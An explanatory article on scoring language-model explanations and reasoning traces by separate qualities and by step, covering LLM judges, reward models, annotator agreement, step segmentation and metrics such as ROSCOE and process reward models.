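# Scoring explanations by quality and by step as feedback for language models

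## What does a single score for an explanation leave out?

Scoring an explanation by quality and by step means giving separate marks for qualities such as truth and clarity, and marking each part of the text instead of only the whole. An explanation here is text in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, justifies an answer. Some models write the explanation after the answer, while others first write a reasoning trace, a sequence of steps that leads to the answer. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, describe the usual way of dividing a trace, which is to count each sentence or paragraph as a step. A grader can then score each step on its own.

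### Who gives the score, and what it is for

People were the first to grade language models' responses. A developer shows them a question and one or more responses, and they either rate each response on a scale or pick the better of two. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo noted in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that a single overall score had become the standard way to judge open-ended text.

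Human ratings take time and money, so many developers now prompt a large language model (LLM) to grade the text instead, and call it an LLM judge. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints an early and much-copied judge prompt. It tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then to write a short comparison and give one verdict: A, B or a tie. That verdict doesn't show how the two answers compared on each of the six qualities. How far it can be trusted depends on the judge and the task. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 models as judges over 541,000 judgements, and some moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another.

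A reward model is a model trained for the one job of scoring. In the standard recipe, which Lambert sets out, raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each response a number r such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The reward model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two numbers. If they are equal, it predicts that raters will split evenly, and if A's is higher by 2, it predicts that they will choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. But the records contain only the choices, not the raters' reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the model may therefore learn to reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant to the question, if most of the preferred responses in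 the data happen to be detailed or polite.

Researchers average scores from any of these graders over many questions to compare models, often on a public leaderboard. Developers also use the scores to choose among sampled outputs. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses to one question, a reward model scores each, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, stresses that this method does not change the model that wrote the responses.

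Training does change it. In reinforcement learning the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters θ, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by a rule of this shape:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(response | question).

The first factor on the right, Ψ, is one number that the algorithm computes from the reward, often by comparing the response with an average one. The second is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that response more likely. The update makes the response more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if Ψ is negative.

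### Two explanations with the same mark

Suppose that a metal spoon and a wooden spoon have lain in the same drawer overnight, and someone asks two models which will feel colder. Both answer, correctly, that the metal one will. The first model explains:

"Heat leaves the hand faster through the metal one than through the wooden one. Both are at the drawer's temperature, which is lower than the hand's, so the skin is what gets colder."

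The second explains:

"Both spoons were in the same drawer all night. Metal settles a few degrees below the temperature of its surroundings, while wood settles at that temperature. So the metal spoon is colder when you touch it."

The first explanation is true but badly worded, while the second is easy to follow but wrong, since objects left together overnight reach the same temperature. A rater who marks accuracy and clarity from 1 to 5 might give the first explanation 5 and 1, and the second 1 and 5, so both average 3. A leaderboard would show a tie, best-of-N sampling would have no basis for choosing between them, and a training run would push the model towards both by the same amount. Yet the first needs editing and the second needs to be replaced, and the average doesn't show which is which. This is an example of compensation, in which a high mark on one quality makes up for a low mark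 on another.

Raters may not weigh correctness and clarity equally, and some evidence suggests they give more weight to clarity. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark 900 responses for ten kinds of error, while a separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. In a regression of the ratings on the errors, refusing to answer lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the material in the request lowered it much less. The researchers then told the models to write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did in their own careful annotation, and the gap was wider for assertive text. Overall quality ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by 2023 models, so applying these findings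 to explanations is an inference.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with a model's answer. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged. Each condition had 25 people. One group saw explanations that argued only for the answer. In 83.0% of cases, they said the explanation helped them understand how the model had reached its answer, the highest rate for any type of explanation. They also accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 54.2% among people who saw no explanation. Another group read arguments for and against the answer. They found the explanation helpful in 72.4% of cases and accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers.

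A developer who had only the helpfulness ratings would pick the one-sided explanations. However, reporting the acceptance rates to one decimal place overstates their precision, because each is based on roughly a hundred judgements. The difference between 58.0% and 54.2% is about four judgements, and even the eleven-point difference could be due to chance.

### Checking a score against its users

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) made a general argument against relying on a single proxy score. A proxy score is an automatic measure that stands in for benefit to users, typically by counting the overlap between a system's explanation and one that a human annotator prepared. They argued that proxy scores can differ from what users perceive, that one score conflates several qualities, and that a leaderboard built on one score hides the trade-offs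 between systems.

They back the point about conflation with a thought experiment. Take an explanation that convinces users and also reflects how system A reached its answer. Now replace A with system B, which reaches the same answer by another route, and keep the explanation. It is as convincing as before, but it is no longer faithful, which is to say that it no longer reflects how the system actually reached its answer. One quality has changed while the other has stayed put, so a single number cannot track both. (Having made the point, Schuff and colleagues set faithfulness aside and study only qualities that a reader can perceive.)

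Their evidence comes from HotpotQA, a public leaderboard for question answering. A system receives a question with parts of ten Wikipedia articles and must return an answer and the sentences that support it. Those sentences count as the explanation, which is narrower than the free text a chatbot writes. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint-F1, which is built from precision and recall. Precision is the share of the returned material that is correct, and recall is the share of the correct material that the system returned. For each question, joint-F1 multiplies the precision of the answer by the precision of the sentences, does the same for recall, and combines the two products into one score. The conflation starts with the multiplication, because a joint recall of 0.5 can mean a complete answer with half of the needed sentences, or half of an answer with all of them.

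Schuff and colleagues recruited 75 crowdworkers to rate ten real systems from the leaderboard and five artificial ones built from the dataset's human annotations (the "gold" answers and sentences). Each system had five raters, and each rater saw 25 questions. They judged whether each answer was correct, and rated from 1 to 7 how much the explanation helped them make that judgment and understand how the model had arrived at the answer. At the end, they rated the system's usability and the mental effort it required. The researchers also timed them.

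Most rank correlations between the automatic scores and the human measures were below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orderings. One artificial system gave the gold answer with every sentence of all ten articles. Its joint-F1 was 0.12, far below any real system, but users rated its usability 85.8 out of 100, slightly higher than the 83.3 they gave the gold answers with only the gold sentences. Another artificial system gave random answers with the gold sentences. Users rated its explanations 5.4 for help in checking the answer and 2.1 for insight into how the model got there, which makes sense, because good evidence helps users see that an answer is wrong. Averaging the two ratings gives a score near the middle of the scale and hides the difference between them.

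A factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, put joint-F1 in a group with no human ratings. This is evidence against using joint-F1 as a stand-in for what users perceive. The analysis is weaker evidence that users perceive several distinct qualities, because their explanation ratings all fell into one group.

The correlation between joint-F1 and the human ratings also fell over successive twelve-month windows of submissions, from moderately positive to negative. Schuff and colleagues interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The trend is suggestive at best, because only ten real systems have human ratings and each window contains just a handful of them.

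The ranking of systems also depended on the measure. S2G-large was fourth among the real systems by joint-F1 and third by usability, but last by a score for how often the answer appears inside the supporting sentences. The gold annotations came first by joint-F1 and ninth by usability. Each system had five raters and agreement among them was low, so no single rank is strong evidence. But earlier work also found that automatic scores match human ratings poorly. Schuff and colleagues cite a study by Kayser and colleagues of explanations for questions about images, in which the best of ten automatic scores had an average correlation of only 0.29 with human ratings.

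The researchers instead compare systems without forcing them into one order. A system is Pareto efficient if no other system does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. All Pareto efficient systems share first place. The researchers then remove them, give second place to the efficient systems among the rest, and repeat until none remain. Nobody has to decide how to weigh clarity against accuracy. Using the human ratings, they placed eight of the fifteen systems first, six second and one third.

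One of the eight was the system with random answers and gold sentences. It ranked there because no other system was both as quick and as easy to judge. So a Pareto ranking can place a system high even if it fails at its main task, provided it does well enough on something else. Schuff and colleagues also warn that with many scores and few systems, almost every system ends up in first place.

### A table in place of a number

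Graders can split a score by quality, and researchers call each separately scored quality an aspect, a dimension or a criterion. Graders can also split a score by step, and they have a strong reason to do this for reasoning traces, because a correct answer does not show that the steps before it were sound. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark on which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% for olympiad-level mathematics problems. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that final-answer accuracy does little to help researchers find what went wrong inside a solution.

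Together the two refinements give a table, with a row for each step and a column for each aspect. For the second spoon explanation it might look like this, with a dash where a step states a premise and draws no conclusion:

| Step | True | Follows from earlier steps | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both spoons have lain in the same drawer all night. | 5 | – | 5 |
| Metal settles a few degrees below the temperature of its surroundings, while wood settles at that temperature. | 1 | – | 5 |
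| The hand therefore meets a colder object when it touches the metal. | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The first error is in the second row. The third step is also false, but it follows correctly from the second, so its error comes from there and the second step is the one to repair. If the explanation were scored only by aspect, a reader would know that something in it was false but not which step. A reader given only one score per step would know that the second and third steps were weak, but not that they had different kinds of faults.

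The claim to be tested is that a table like this makes feedback easier to interpret. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) makes this claim for scores by aspect, and adds that one overall score may fail to reveal serious faults because errors of different kinds are not interchangeable. The paper's condition is that the judge scores each aspect independently of the others. If a judge lowers an explanation's score for truth merely because it is hard to read, the columns all reflect the same general impression, and the table gives no more information than a single score.

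Most training methods cannot use even a perfect table as it stands. The Ψ in the update rule is one number, and best-of-N sampling has to rank one response first. A leaderboard is still usable with eight systems tied for first place, but a training update must have a definite size. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that reward models that output one number remain the standard in training from human preferences, even though they compress varied preferences. Its own method judges each criterion separately and combines the results outside the judge, so it still needs a rule for combining them. The choice of rule matters a great deal, because averaging the seven marks in the spoon table gives a false explanation a respectable 3.9, while taking the lowest mark gives it 1.

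## Which qualities of an explanation can be scored separately?

The spoon table has columns for truth, following from earlier steps, and clarity, but a grader could have chosen other qualities. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 names that earlier researchers had given to the qualities of explanations and persuasive writing, from adequacy to word choice. Many of the names overlap, and researchers haven't agreed on which to use, so each group draws up a list to suit its own purpose.

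### Where the lists come from

Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024), in *ACORN*, tested whether language models could grade explanations of answers to everyday multiple-choice questions. Four of their eight criteria come from the usual checks on machine-written text: whether the explanation is well written, whether it is related to the question, how much new information it gives, and whether any of it is unnecessary. Language models also make things up and may justify a different answer from the one they chose, so raters check whether the facts are true and which answer the explanation supports. The seventh criterion, drawn from the social sciences, is whether the explanation is contrastive, meaning that it shows why one answer is better than another. The last is an overall rating of 1 to 5 stars, which covers anything the other seven miss.

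One question in the dataset is why a woman woke up. GPT-3.5's answer was the sleeping pills she had taken, not her snoring husband. Raters marked its explanation as well written, related and contrastive, but false, and gave it one star.

Galvan-Sosa and colleagues started from the marking schemes that teachers use for essays. An evaluator first identifies the task, the explanation's readers and its purpose, then considers three types of explanation in order. A commentary states a choice and gives a reason. A justification adds evidence, and an argument adds emotive or hedging language that shows the writer's stance. A good commentary must be grammatical, cohesive, coherent, concise and appropriate, with well-chosen words. A good justification also needs plausible evidence, and a good argument also needs a clear stance. The evaluator answers yes or no to each check and stops at the first level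 where the explanation falls short.

The researchers dropped clarity because they found it too vague, and fluency because it overlapped with grammar and conciseness. They also chose not to assess truth. Evidence counts as plausible if it fits human reasoning and understanding, so an evaluator with the same mistaken belief about metal could rate the second spoon explanation as a good justification.

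Lee and Hockenmaier sorted the criteria that other researchers had applied to reasoning traces into four categories, each of which applies to a single step. Groundedness means that the step agrees with the question and any supplied evidence. Validity means that it contains no logical or computational error. Coherence means that earlier steps have set out what it relies on, and utility means that it helps to reach the correct answer.

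Suppose that a library has 12 shelves with 30 books on each, and lends out 45 books. How many are left? A good trace multiplies 12 by 30 to get 360, then subtracts 45 to get 315. Each of these steps fails one category:

| Category | Step that fails it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | There are 12 shelves with 20 books on each. | The question gives 30 books per shelf. |
| Validity | 12 × 30 = 390. | The product is 360. |
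| Coherence | 360 − 45 = 315 (as the opening step). | No earlier step shows where 360 comes from. |
| Utility | The library lent out an average of 3.75 books per shelf. | This is true, but it doesn't help to find how many are left. |

The step that fails on coherence is still valid, because 360 follows from the question. Lee and Hockenmaier therefore separate coherence from validity, although many papers treat coherence as a kind of validity. One step can fail several categories at once. If the question gives 1955 as the year of Einstein's death, and earlier steps give 1879 as his birth year and 76 as his age at death, then a step that gives 1965 as the year of his death is both ungrounded and invalid.

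The categories are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Some researchers call a step valid only if it follows from the steps before it, while others require only that it not contradict them. Utility can mean that the step belongs to a known solution, or that the model will probably reach the correct answer from that point. Coherence is the most subjective of the four, because people differ on how much a writer may skip. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of an obvious premise, that a part of something is present in that thing, which one team of annotators marked as necessary and another did not.

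### One name for several qualities

Two papers cite this survey as the source of their categories but use different ones. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) scores factuality, validity, coherence and utility. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) scores faithfulness instead of validity, and counts correct calculation as part of utility. An arithmetic error such as "12 × 30 = 390" would therefore lower the validity score in the first paper and the utility score in the second.

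Faithfulness is probably the most confusing of these words. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* it means internal consistency without hidden shortcuts. Lee and Hockenmaier found that it most often means consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which covers both groundedness and validity. Other researchers use it to mean that a trace reflects how the model actually reached its answer, which even a perfectly consistent trace can fail to do.

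Definitions of coherence vary almost as much. Brassard and colleagues treat coherence as part of being well written. For Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, it means that the ideas connect and the whole makes sense. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) has annotators rate it from 0 to 100, based on whether a model keeps to one ethical framework, moves logically from step to step and avoids contradicting itself. In the survey's scheme, a contradiction would count against validity.

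Papers may use the same name for scores that measure different things, or different names for scores that measure the same thing. Some use "hallucination" for any nonsensical or unsupported statement, and others only for claims that the source material doesn't support. "Factuality" usually means agreement with reliable sources, which doesn't cover the error of miscopying a number from the question into a trace. "Utility" also has a second meaning. Brassard and colleagues cite a study that uses it for how much an explanation helps a human reader to answer.

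### How closely people and models agree

Brassard and colleagues tested 700 crowdworkers, kept 28, and collected ratings from five of them for each of 3,500 explanations. Human writers wrote some of the explanations and GPT-3.5 wrote others. In addition, 500 of the 3,500 were human explanations that GPT-3.5 had rewritten to read more smoothly, so that good writing would not reveal which explanations were good in other ways.

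The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce. They then replaced one randomly chosen person's rating of each explanation with a model's, and calculated alpha again. If it fell, the model was further from the people than they were from one another. In a separate test they compared the model's ratings with the majority vote of all five people. These are the results for GPT-4, the model with the highest average correlation:

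| Criterion | Alpha, five people | Alpha, GPT-4 replacing one person | Correlation of GPT-4 with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer it supports | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Contrastive | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Related | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Overall | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| New information | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Unnecessary information | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Factual | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
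| Well written | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

In the first version of *Acorn* (2024), GPT-4 matched or raised agreement on six of the eight criteria. The other models mostly lowered it, and the researchers concluded that most models were unsuitable as replacements for human raters. A later version added larger and newer models, such as GPT-4o and the biggest Llama 3.1, which mostly maintained or raised agreement. But GPT-4o's average correlation with the human majority was 0.72, the same as GPT-4's.

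A model can raise alpha by siding with the majority more often than a person would. When five people disagree, it can also agree with them about as well as they agree with each other and still differ from their majority vote, so the researchers advise against replacing human raters entirely. They found that the majority vote of three people correlated at 0.89 with that of all five, compared with 0.83 for two people and a model. That comparison favours people, though, because the three were among the five and their own ratings helped decide the majority vote.

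People and GPT-4 were both far better at identifying which answer an explanation supports than at judging whether any of it is unnecessary. To identify the answer, a rater only has to match the explanation's conclusion to a short list of options, whether or not the explanation is true, and many explanations name the option outright. To judge whether a sentence is unnecessary, a rater has to decide whether a reader would miss anything if it were removed, which depends on the reader. One explanation in the dataset says that a captive monkey would live in a zoo, because zoos keep many animals for people to see. A small child might need to be told what a zoo is for, though an adult wouldn't.

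The two alphas still make the difference look larger than it is. Only about 17% of the explanations contained anything unnecessary, so two raters who mostly said "no" would often agree by chance, and alpha discounts that agreement. Judging from the label frequencies, two raters gave the same answer roughly 84% of the time on unnecessary information and 90% of the time on the supported answer. These figures are approximate because the frequencies are for majority votes, not individual ratings. Most of the disagreement on unnecessary information is about the small share of explanations that at least one rater thought were padded, which are the cases the criterion is meant to catch.

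### Judges since 2024

On some tasks, the best models agree with experts about as closely as experts agree with one another. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and with those of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, at 0.59. A weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. Astra fell short of the experts only on soundness, the quality the experts agreed on least.

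*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports something similar for explanations of what parts of a neural network do. It measures agreement with kappa, which discounts chance agreement as alpha does. Judges and people agreed at 0.86 on task accuracy and 0.75 on the quality of the description, but only 0.48 on whether the plan for checking the explanation was sound. People also agreed less with one another about the plan.

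Soundness looks hard for everyone to score, but the difficulty of scoring other qualities varies. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), a judge's fluency scores for 100 model outputs correlated with human scores at 0.75, and its factuality scores at 0.86. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges agreed with experts on the fluency of summaries less often than chance would predict. Small models trained on the judges' internal activity recovered the experts' fluency scores with an alpha of 0.42 to 0.60, so that activity may have contained information that the judges' scores didn't reflect. Sometimes a more subjective quality is easier to score. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a judge matched experienced maths tutors better on whether a response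 was caring (0.79) than on whether it was useful (0.54).

How well a judge agrees with people also depends on who those people are. In the study of summaries, crowdworkers gave a 4 more often than any other score on all four criteria, and their ratings didn't correlate with the experts' on any of them. The judges agreed more with the experts than with the crowdworkers on every criterion except fluency. A judge's low correlation with crowdworkers may therefore be due to unreliable crowd ratings, although Brassard and colleagues chose their crowdworkers more carefully than most.

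The highest figure, 0.92, needs the most care. It is the correlation in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) between a judge's scores for the quality of justifications and the average scores of 16 experts. Pairs of experts correlated at only 0.16 across all the qualities. Part of that gap arises because averaging cancels out individual quirks. An expert who correlates with each colleague at 0.16 would correlate with the average of the other fifteen at about 0.34. The judge did far better, but the p-value implies that it rated only about ten items. It also gave lower scores, averaging 3.30 where the experts averaged 4.45, so it would fail many justifications that the experts would pass. The correlation doesn't reflect this difference because it shows only that the judge and the experts put explanations in a similar order.

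Ordinary users' ratings are harder for judges to match. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) had three judges rate models' explanations of their own answers. The judges broadly agreed on coherence, but one judge's trustworthiness scores were unrelated to those of the other two. No judge's scores correlated significantly with those of the people in a user study, although the study was small and the best correlations were around 0.5.

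Precise definitions seem to help annotators agree. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) defines all five levels of its relevance scale, from text with no relevant content to several connected steps that address the question. Annotators who rated 402 texts with it reached a reliability of 0.92. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), agreement on labels for a reasoning model's traces rose from a kappa of 0.29 to 0.48 when the researchers changed the labelling scheme, though they had only 34 traces from that model.

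*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) reports a much larger test for single steps. Its annotators called a step sound if the supplied documents supported every factual claim in it and every inference followed from those documents or from earlier steps. Two annotators gave the same label to 95% of 12,101 steps, for a kappa of 0.73. However, nine in ten steps were sound, and when one annotator marked a step as unsound, the other did so only about three times in four.

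### Finding out what is wrong

Agreement matters because people want to use the scores to find faults. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues tried this on CUBE, a dataset of about 26,000 explanations. Six language models wrote nearly all of them, and seven people wrote the rest. The writers completed a story, named a logical fallacy, answered a question about a passage or graded an essay, and then explained their choice. Two experts rated 920 of the explanations. GPT-4o rated those and another 4,140, so most of the dataset has no ratings.

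Few of the 920 explanations were bad. When a model's explanation failed, it was almost always because it wasn't concise, which accounted for an average of 97% of failures for open models and 99% for closed ones. One bad example retells the story from the question instead of giving a reason, although the prompt told the models not to paraphrase the text they were given. People's explanations failed more often on coherence, except those by professional language examiners, which mostly failed on grammar.

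These results depend heavily on the rubric. It has no check for truth, so a false statement could count as a fault only if the evaluator found it implausible. Its standard for conciseness is also debatable. An explanation that repeats what happens in the chosen ending fails, but one that says only that the ending "accurately reflects the sequence of events" passes, though it is shorter only because it gives the reader even less of a reason.

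The critic model in *Digital Socrates* (Gu, Tafjord and Clark, 2023) identifies an explanation's worst flaw instead of scoring every quality. It states the flaw in a sentence and assigns it to one of eight types, such as incorrect information, incorrect reasoning or an answer that doesn't match the explanation. It then gives one general and one specific suggestion, and grades the explanation from 0 to 5.

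In one of their examples, a man notices that his lawnmower engine is loud and hot, and the question is what the heat and noise represent. The correct answer is an increase in entropy. GPT-3.5 chose mechanical advantage, and its explanation was that the heat and noise come from converting the fuel's energy into mechanical energy. The critic marked that statement as incorrect information and gave the explanation a 2. It also explained the difference between mechanical and thermal energy and traced the heat to friction and combustion. A reader learns much more from this feedback than from the score alone. But neither suggestion mentions entropy, so someone who followed both could still miss the correct answer.

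Gu and colleagues had crowdworkers check critiques of explanations for 270 questions. The crowdworkers rated 92% of GPT-4's critiques as good, compared with 82% and 75% for two much smaller models that the researchers had trained. In 81% to 84% of cases, the three models named a type of flaw that the crowdworkers had also named, and in 87% or 88% they gave a grade within one point of the crowdworkers' grade. Both tests are lenient, because a crowdworker could name several flaws and one point is a fifth of the scale. The models' grades correlated with human grades at 0.73 to 0.76, about the same as GPT-4's overall ratings in ACORN.

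Identifying the type of flaw can also reveal differences between models with similar accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama2-70B were about equally accurate on science questions, but when they were wrong, Llama2-70B more often had its facts wrong, while GPT-3.5 more often gave an answer that its own explanation didn't support. Gu and colleagues suggest that Llama2-70B might benefit from looking up facts, and GPT-3.5 from checking its answer against its explanation. However, naming only one flaw leaves everything else unreported. The critic also relies on its own knowledge, so it can misidentify flaws.

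### Whether a list can be complete

ACORN's overall star rating gives a rough idea of how much its other criteria leave out. Brassard and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict it from the other seven ratings. New information mattered most to the predictions, with 58% of the total importance, followed by factual accuracy with 20%. Relevance had no importance, probably because raters judged 93% of the explanations relevant. The size of the model's errors implies that it left at least a fifth of the variation in the star ratings unexplained. Some of that must be noise, and the rest would be qualities that people cared about but the criteria didn't cover.

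Missing criteria are easy to spot once an explanation has a specific purpose. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) graded explanations of software failures. Because programmers read these explanations to find out what to change, the three researchers checked whether each one identifies the problem, traces how it led to the failure and suggests a concrete next step. *XAI-Arena* (2026), which grades explanations of what AI systems do, also scores actionability, along with transparency about the system's logic. Of its eight dimensions, these two received the lowest average ratings and clarity received the highest, so the explanations would have looked much better if they had been scored only on clarity and simplicity.

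Scores for single steps don't measure whether the trace as a whole establishes its answer. As the title *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* suggests, a trace can fail to do so even when every step is sound. Lee and Hockenmaier point to the opposite problem in models that write long traces and correct themselves. A wrong step scores badly on validity and utility even if the model later corrects it, although a reader would want the model to catch its errors.

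A list of qualities can be complete only for a stated purpose. Brassard and colleagues say that theirs reflects the needs of researchers who use explanations to diagnose models.

### Disagreement as error or opinion

When two raters disagree about which answer an explanation supports, one of them has usually misread it, and a majority vote is a sensible way to correct the mistake. But raters who disagree about whether a sentence is unnecessary may both have read it carefully and have different readers in mind. Brassard and colleagues accept that disagreement can reflect real differences of opinion, but they still treat the majority vote as the truth in their main comparison and break ties in favour of the better rating.

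The two experts who rated the CUBE explanations seem to have drawn the line between evidence and persuasion in different places. One labelled 406 explanations as justifications and 221 as arguments, while the other labelled 229 as justifications and 422 as arguments. Careless errors would tend to go in both directions, so this looks more like a difference of opinion. With these totals, the experts can't have chosen the same type for more than 714 of the 920 explanations, or 78%. The researchers' own measure put their agreement on type at 0.86, but it hides the disagreement by giving partial credit for neighbouring types.

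Clearer definitions can change where raters draw such a line, but they don't show that the raters now share the same opinion. If the guidelines say that any hedge, such as "presumably", makes an explanation an argument, raters can agree on the label and still differ on whether the writer was trying to persuade anyone. Having the same people rate the same explanations again a few weeks later would be a more direct test, because slips would mostly change between rounds while real differences of opinion would remain.

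## How is an explanation scored step by step?

To fill in a table like the one for the spoons, a grader has to divide the text into steps, decide how much of it to read before judging each step, and then score the step on each aspect. Take a sum about shopping. Maya buys three notebooks at £2.40 each and a pen at £1.50. She pays with a £20 note. How much change does she get? The correct answer is £11.30, but suppose that a model writes the four steps below. A grader could mark them on the four categories from Lee and Hockenmaier's survey like this:

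| Step | Groundedness | Validity | Coherence | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The notebooks cost 3 × £2.40 = £7.20. | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2. A £20 note is worth the same as two £10 notes. | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 3. To find the change, subtract £8.70 from £20. | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| 4. £20 − £8.70 = £12.30, so the change is £12.30. | pass | fail | pass | fail |

The remark about £10 notes is true, but it doesn't help find the change. Step 3 uses the right total, but the model never added the price of the pen, so a reader can't see where £8.70 came from. A lenient grader might still pass step 3 on coherence, since most readers can add £1.50 to £7.20 in their heads. The last step gets the subtraction wrong by a pound, and it also fails on utility because it ends the trace on a wrong answer.

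### Where a step begins and ends

Most researchers start a new step at every blank line, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). That paper does so only when the blank line follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, which helps with traces that contain code or long algebra. It then numbers the steps so that a judge can cite the faulty one. *TRACES* (2026) found no agreed definition of a step. The alternatives it lists are cutting at every sentence or word, making the model write a special marker between steps, and asking a model to divide the text.

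Where the steps are divided changes the scores even if the words stay the same. Three of Maya's four steps are valid, or 75%. If the model had put the last two lines in one paragraph, two of three would be valid, or 67%, and a single row would fail on coherence, validity and utility. If it had written everything as one paragraph, the solution would be one step, and the table would no longer show where it went wrong. If the steps are cut too finely, a grader might receive "£20 − £8.70" without the result and have no calculation to check. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that models trained to score steps can mark down valid reasoning just because it was split at an awkward point.

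How much the splitting rule matters depends on how the model lays out its text. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), the prompt told models to put each step on its own line, but the program split the traces at blank lines. A trace that followed the instruction exactly was therefore counted as a single step. The study excluded problems with fewer than two steps, which removed 185 of 1,319 problems (14%) for a Mistral model and almost none for some of the others. Differences between those models' results would therefore partly reflect their formatting.

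Paragraphs are still a reasonable default step. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) labelled the kinds of mental process in reasoning traces, such as deriving a result or organising information, and found only one kind in 82.2% of paragraphs. In a sample of 100 traces, splitting by sentence instead of paragraph raised the share of units with only one kind from 73.2% to 89.0%. It also raised the average number of units to label from about 112 to 182 per trace, while the overall mix of processes changed little.

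A third approach divides the text by purpose. *StepWiser* (2025) instructs a language model to give each chunk one purpose and an unbroken line of thought, and to start a new chunk when the work enters a new phase, such as checking the answer. Under these rules, Maya's last two steps would probably become one. But *Reasoning Jury* cautions that a language model may divide the same trace differently each time, and may even alter the text.

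### Scores from embeddings

In *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) proposed 18 automatic scores for reasoning traces that are split into steps, and many of these scores use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

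To check how well step i matches the question, ROSCOE compares its embedding hᵢ with the embedding sⱼ of every sentence in the question and keeps the best match:

alignment of step i = (1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)) / 2.

Maya's question has three sentences, about what she bought, how she paid and what to find. Suppose step 1 has cosines of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4 with them. The highest is 0.8, so the step's alignment is (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.90. If the highest cosines for the other three steps are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, their alignments are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.85. The average of the four, 0.85, is the trace's "Faithfulness-Step" score, which is meant to measure groundedness despite its name.

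It is also of little use on this trace. The remark about £10 notes scores well because it resembles the sentence about paying with a £20 note. Correcting £12.30 to £11.30 would probably leave the last step's embedding almost unchanged, so the right and wrong answers would get nearly the same score. Even a step whose embedding is orthogonal to that of every sentence in the question would get 0.5.

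ROSCOE also scores traces for contradictions and gaps. For contradictions, a classifier estimates the probability that each pair of steps conflicts, and the score is 1 minus the highest probability. For gaps, ROSCOE compares the trace with a reference solution and finds the reference step with the weakest match. That might catch the missing sum, £7.20 + £1.50 = £8.70, but somebody has to write the reference first, and a trace that takes another valid route may score badly.

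These scores generally did better than older measures of text similarity on the 11 datasets that Golovneva and colleagues used. Language models have since become better than this kind of tool at judging logic. On one later benchmark, Lee and Hockenmaier report that a classifier for pairs of sentences judged groundedness accurately but was more than ten percentage points less accurate than prompted language models at judging validity.

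### Reward models trained on human labels

A process reward model learns to score steps from labelled examples. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number. It reads the question and the solution, and at the end of each step i it gives a probability rᵢ that the step is good. If the label yᵢ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, training adjusts the model to reduce

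loss = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)].

For a step labeled good, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.30. The model therefore learns to reproduce the labels, regardless of what they measure.

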